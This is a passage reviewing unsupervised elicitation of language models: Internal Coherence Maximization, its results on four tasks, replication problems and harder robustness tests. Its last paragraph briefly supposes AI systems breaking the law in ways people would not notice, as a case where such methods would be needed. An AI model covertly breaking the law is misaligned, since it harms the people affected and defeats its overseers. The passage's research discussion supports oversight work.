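Developers can also use labels that don't come from raters. A pretrained model may already distinguish accurate answers from inaccurate ones, in which case training only has to draw out that distinction. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) proposed a way to do this called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each one from the others.

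Suppose the unlabeled claims are "5 + 5 = 8", "3 + 4 = 7" and "5 + 5 = 10". If the labels are "false", "true" and "true", a model that has seen any two of them can easily guess the third, because they all follow from one concept, correct arithmetic. If they are "true", "true" and "false", no familiar concept connects them. The score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α × P(D) − I(D).

To compute P(D), the program hides each label in turn, has the model predict it from all the others, and adds up the log probabilities the model gives the hidden labels. I(D) is the number of contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty for contradictions, the search may give every claim the same label, which is easy to predict but useless.

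The search starts with about eight randomly labeled examples. At each step it picks another example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises. It sometimes also keeps a change that lowers the score, which helps it escape a poor start, but it does this less often over time. Developers then train the model on the finished labels.

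Wen and colleagues tested ICM on four tasks with open models from Meta. The models had to judge solutions to school mathematics problems, answers to questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and pairs of chatbot answers (Alpaca). The fourth task was to pick which of two blog posts a man had written.

| Task | Accuracy with the comparison labels | Accuracy with GPT-4o's labels | Accuracy with ICM |
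|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 78.1% (correct labels) | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0% (correct labels) | 81.9% | 90.9% |
| Alpaca | 65.5% (one person's choice per pair) | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Blog authors | 80.5% (correct labels) | 77.0% | 79.7% |

ICM came close to correct labels on three tasks and beat human labels on Alpaca. On the blog posts, human annotators were right only about 60% of the time, so ICM drew out an ability for which people could not have provided accurate labels.

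The Alpaca result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Wen and colleagues treated the majority choice of four people as the right answer. The result shows only that ICM matched the typical rater better than labels from single raters did. A mistake that most people make would count as correct, so this test can't show whether ICM avoids such mistakes.

Training on GPT-4o's labels for Alpaca gave nearly the same accuracy as training on human labels. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data used to train commercial chatbots may limit how well the chatbots judge helpfulness. If so, a chatbot that assists raters might repeat human raters' mistakes to them.

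Wen and colleagues also compared ICM's labels with equally accurate labels whose mistakes were random, and the models did much better with ICM's labels. Burns and colleagues found the opposite when they replaced a supervisor's mistakes with random ones. Wen and colleagues suspect that the models did better because ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. Random mistakes may also have had little chance to average out, because the models read only a few examples, all in a prompt.

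In their largest test, Wen and colleagues used 5,000 comparisons labeled without human help to train a reward model for a version of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the resulting assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-quality human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another Anthropic reward model, so they show only how that model rated the answers. An earlier version of the paper reported a clearer advantage with a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The unsupervised reward model was more accurate than the human-supervised one (75.0% against 72.2%), and the assistant trained with it won 60% of direct comparisons.

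### Why coherent labels need not be true

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation for why ICM works. A large model can fit a small set of labels in many ways, so it needs a preference among them. Maximizing coherence amounts to preferring the labels that the pretrained model can describe in the fewest bits. The paper argues that a pretrained model is the best available source of this preference because it has learned from the largest available sample of data.

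Because ICM uses no rater's labels, a rule that models a rater's mistakes no longer gains an advantage by fitting them. ICM instead favors the concept that is simplest for the pretrained model, which might be accuracy. But a model trained on the writing of millions of people may also have a short description of what people generally believe.

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on an extreme case, an imagined person's preference for any poem that mentions the sun. The model could not guess this preference, because they asked it only to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than chance. Some human guidance is therefore still necessary, and they suggest that people could write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

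Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that much simpler methods come close to ICM on the same tasks. For Alpaca, showing the model one example with a random label brought it within a percentage point of its accuracy with several correctly labeled examples. For Alpaca and school mathematics, training on the model's own first guesses, after removing contradictions, almost matched training on correct labels. Benchmarks like these are therefore easy to do well on without correct labels. The small training sets also narrowed the gap between the unsupervised methods and training on correct labels. With more than ten times as many examples, training on correct labels improved accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while the simple methods improved much less or not at all, and some fell almost to chance. They did not test ICM itself at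 that scale.

They also had trouble reproducing ICM. Using the original code and settings, they saw the accuracy of its labels on Alpaca rise to about 75% and then fall to about 46% before the search finished. Without correct labels, a developer would not know when to stop the search.

TruthfulQA is the most relevant of the four tasks because its questions target false beliefs that people share, but its result may be inflated. Its contradiction check uses the correct labels to decide which answers must receive the same label. For one question, about the largest European city that is not a seat of national government, the check can require several different wrong answers to have the same label. If the model recognizes one of them as obviously wrong, it labels the others correctly too.

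### Three harder tests

Canavan and colleagues built datasets that lack the convenient features of these benchmarks. They tested methods that use no labels and methods that learn from easy labeled examples. Instead of ICM, they used a procedure that needs less computation and repeatedly feeds the model's own predictions back to it as examples. Earlier work had found this procedure about as accurate as ICM.

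Their first test, already described, added misleading features to mathematics problems. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Most lost less than 5 points from extra punctuation and less than 2 from a change of tense. In another dataset, the task was to judge whether online comments were sexually explicit. With one exception, the methods' answers matched whether a comment was toxic about as well as whether it was explicit, or better.

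The second test used training sets in which one kind of example was rare, as in the running example. The methods had to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones after training on sets that were 50%, 99% or 100% safe. Each method's score was the chance that it would rank a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing would score 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe, no method scored above 0.75 except a simple classifier trained on easy statements about which of two numbers is larger. It scored 0.87 with a model of 70 billion parameters but only 0.67 with one of 8 billion. Easy labels can therefore help with a very different task, but model size made a large difference here.

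The third test mixed mathematics problems with political opinions, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would be confident about the mathematics and uncertain about the opinions, but all of the methods were about equally confident about both. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), a summary by the same researchers, reports that the method that reuses its own predictions classified all politically liberal answers as correct. A developer who treated that method's confidence as a sign of accuracy would have mistaken political opinions for facts.

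The researchers also trained a classifier on both easy labels and the model's internal consistency, hoping that the easy labels would rule out irrelevant concepts. They also combined many classifiers, hoping that at least some would track the truth. Both methods helped in some cases but not reliably. For example, one combination sorted political statements by factual correctness rather than political leaning, but failed to separate explicit comments from toxic ones.

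Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had correct labels for testing. Developers would most want such methods where nobody has correct labels, for instance to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways that people would not notice. If a method had learned the wrong concept in such a case, it could keep giving confident answers until the harm was done.
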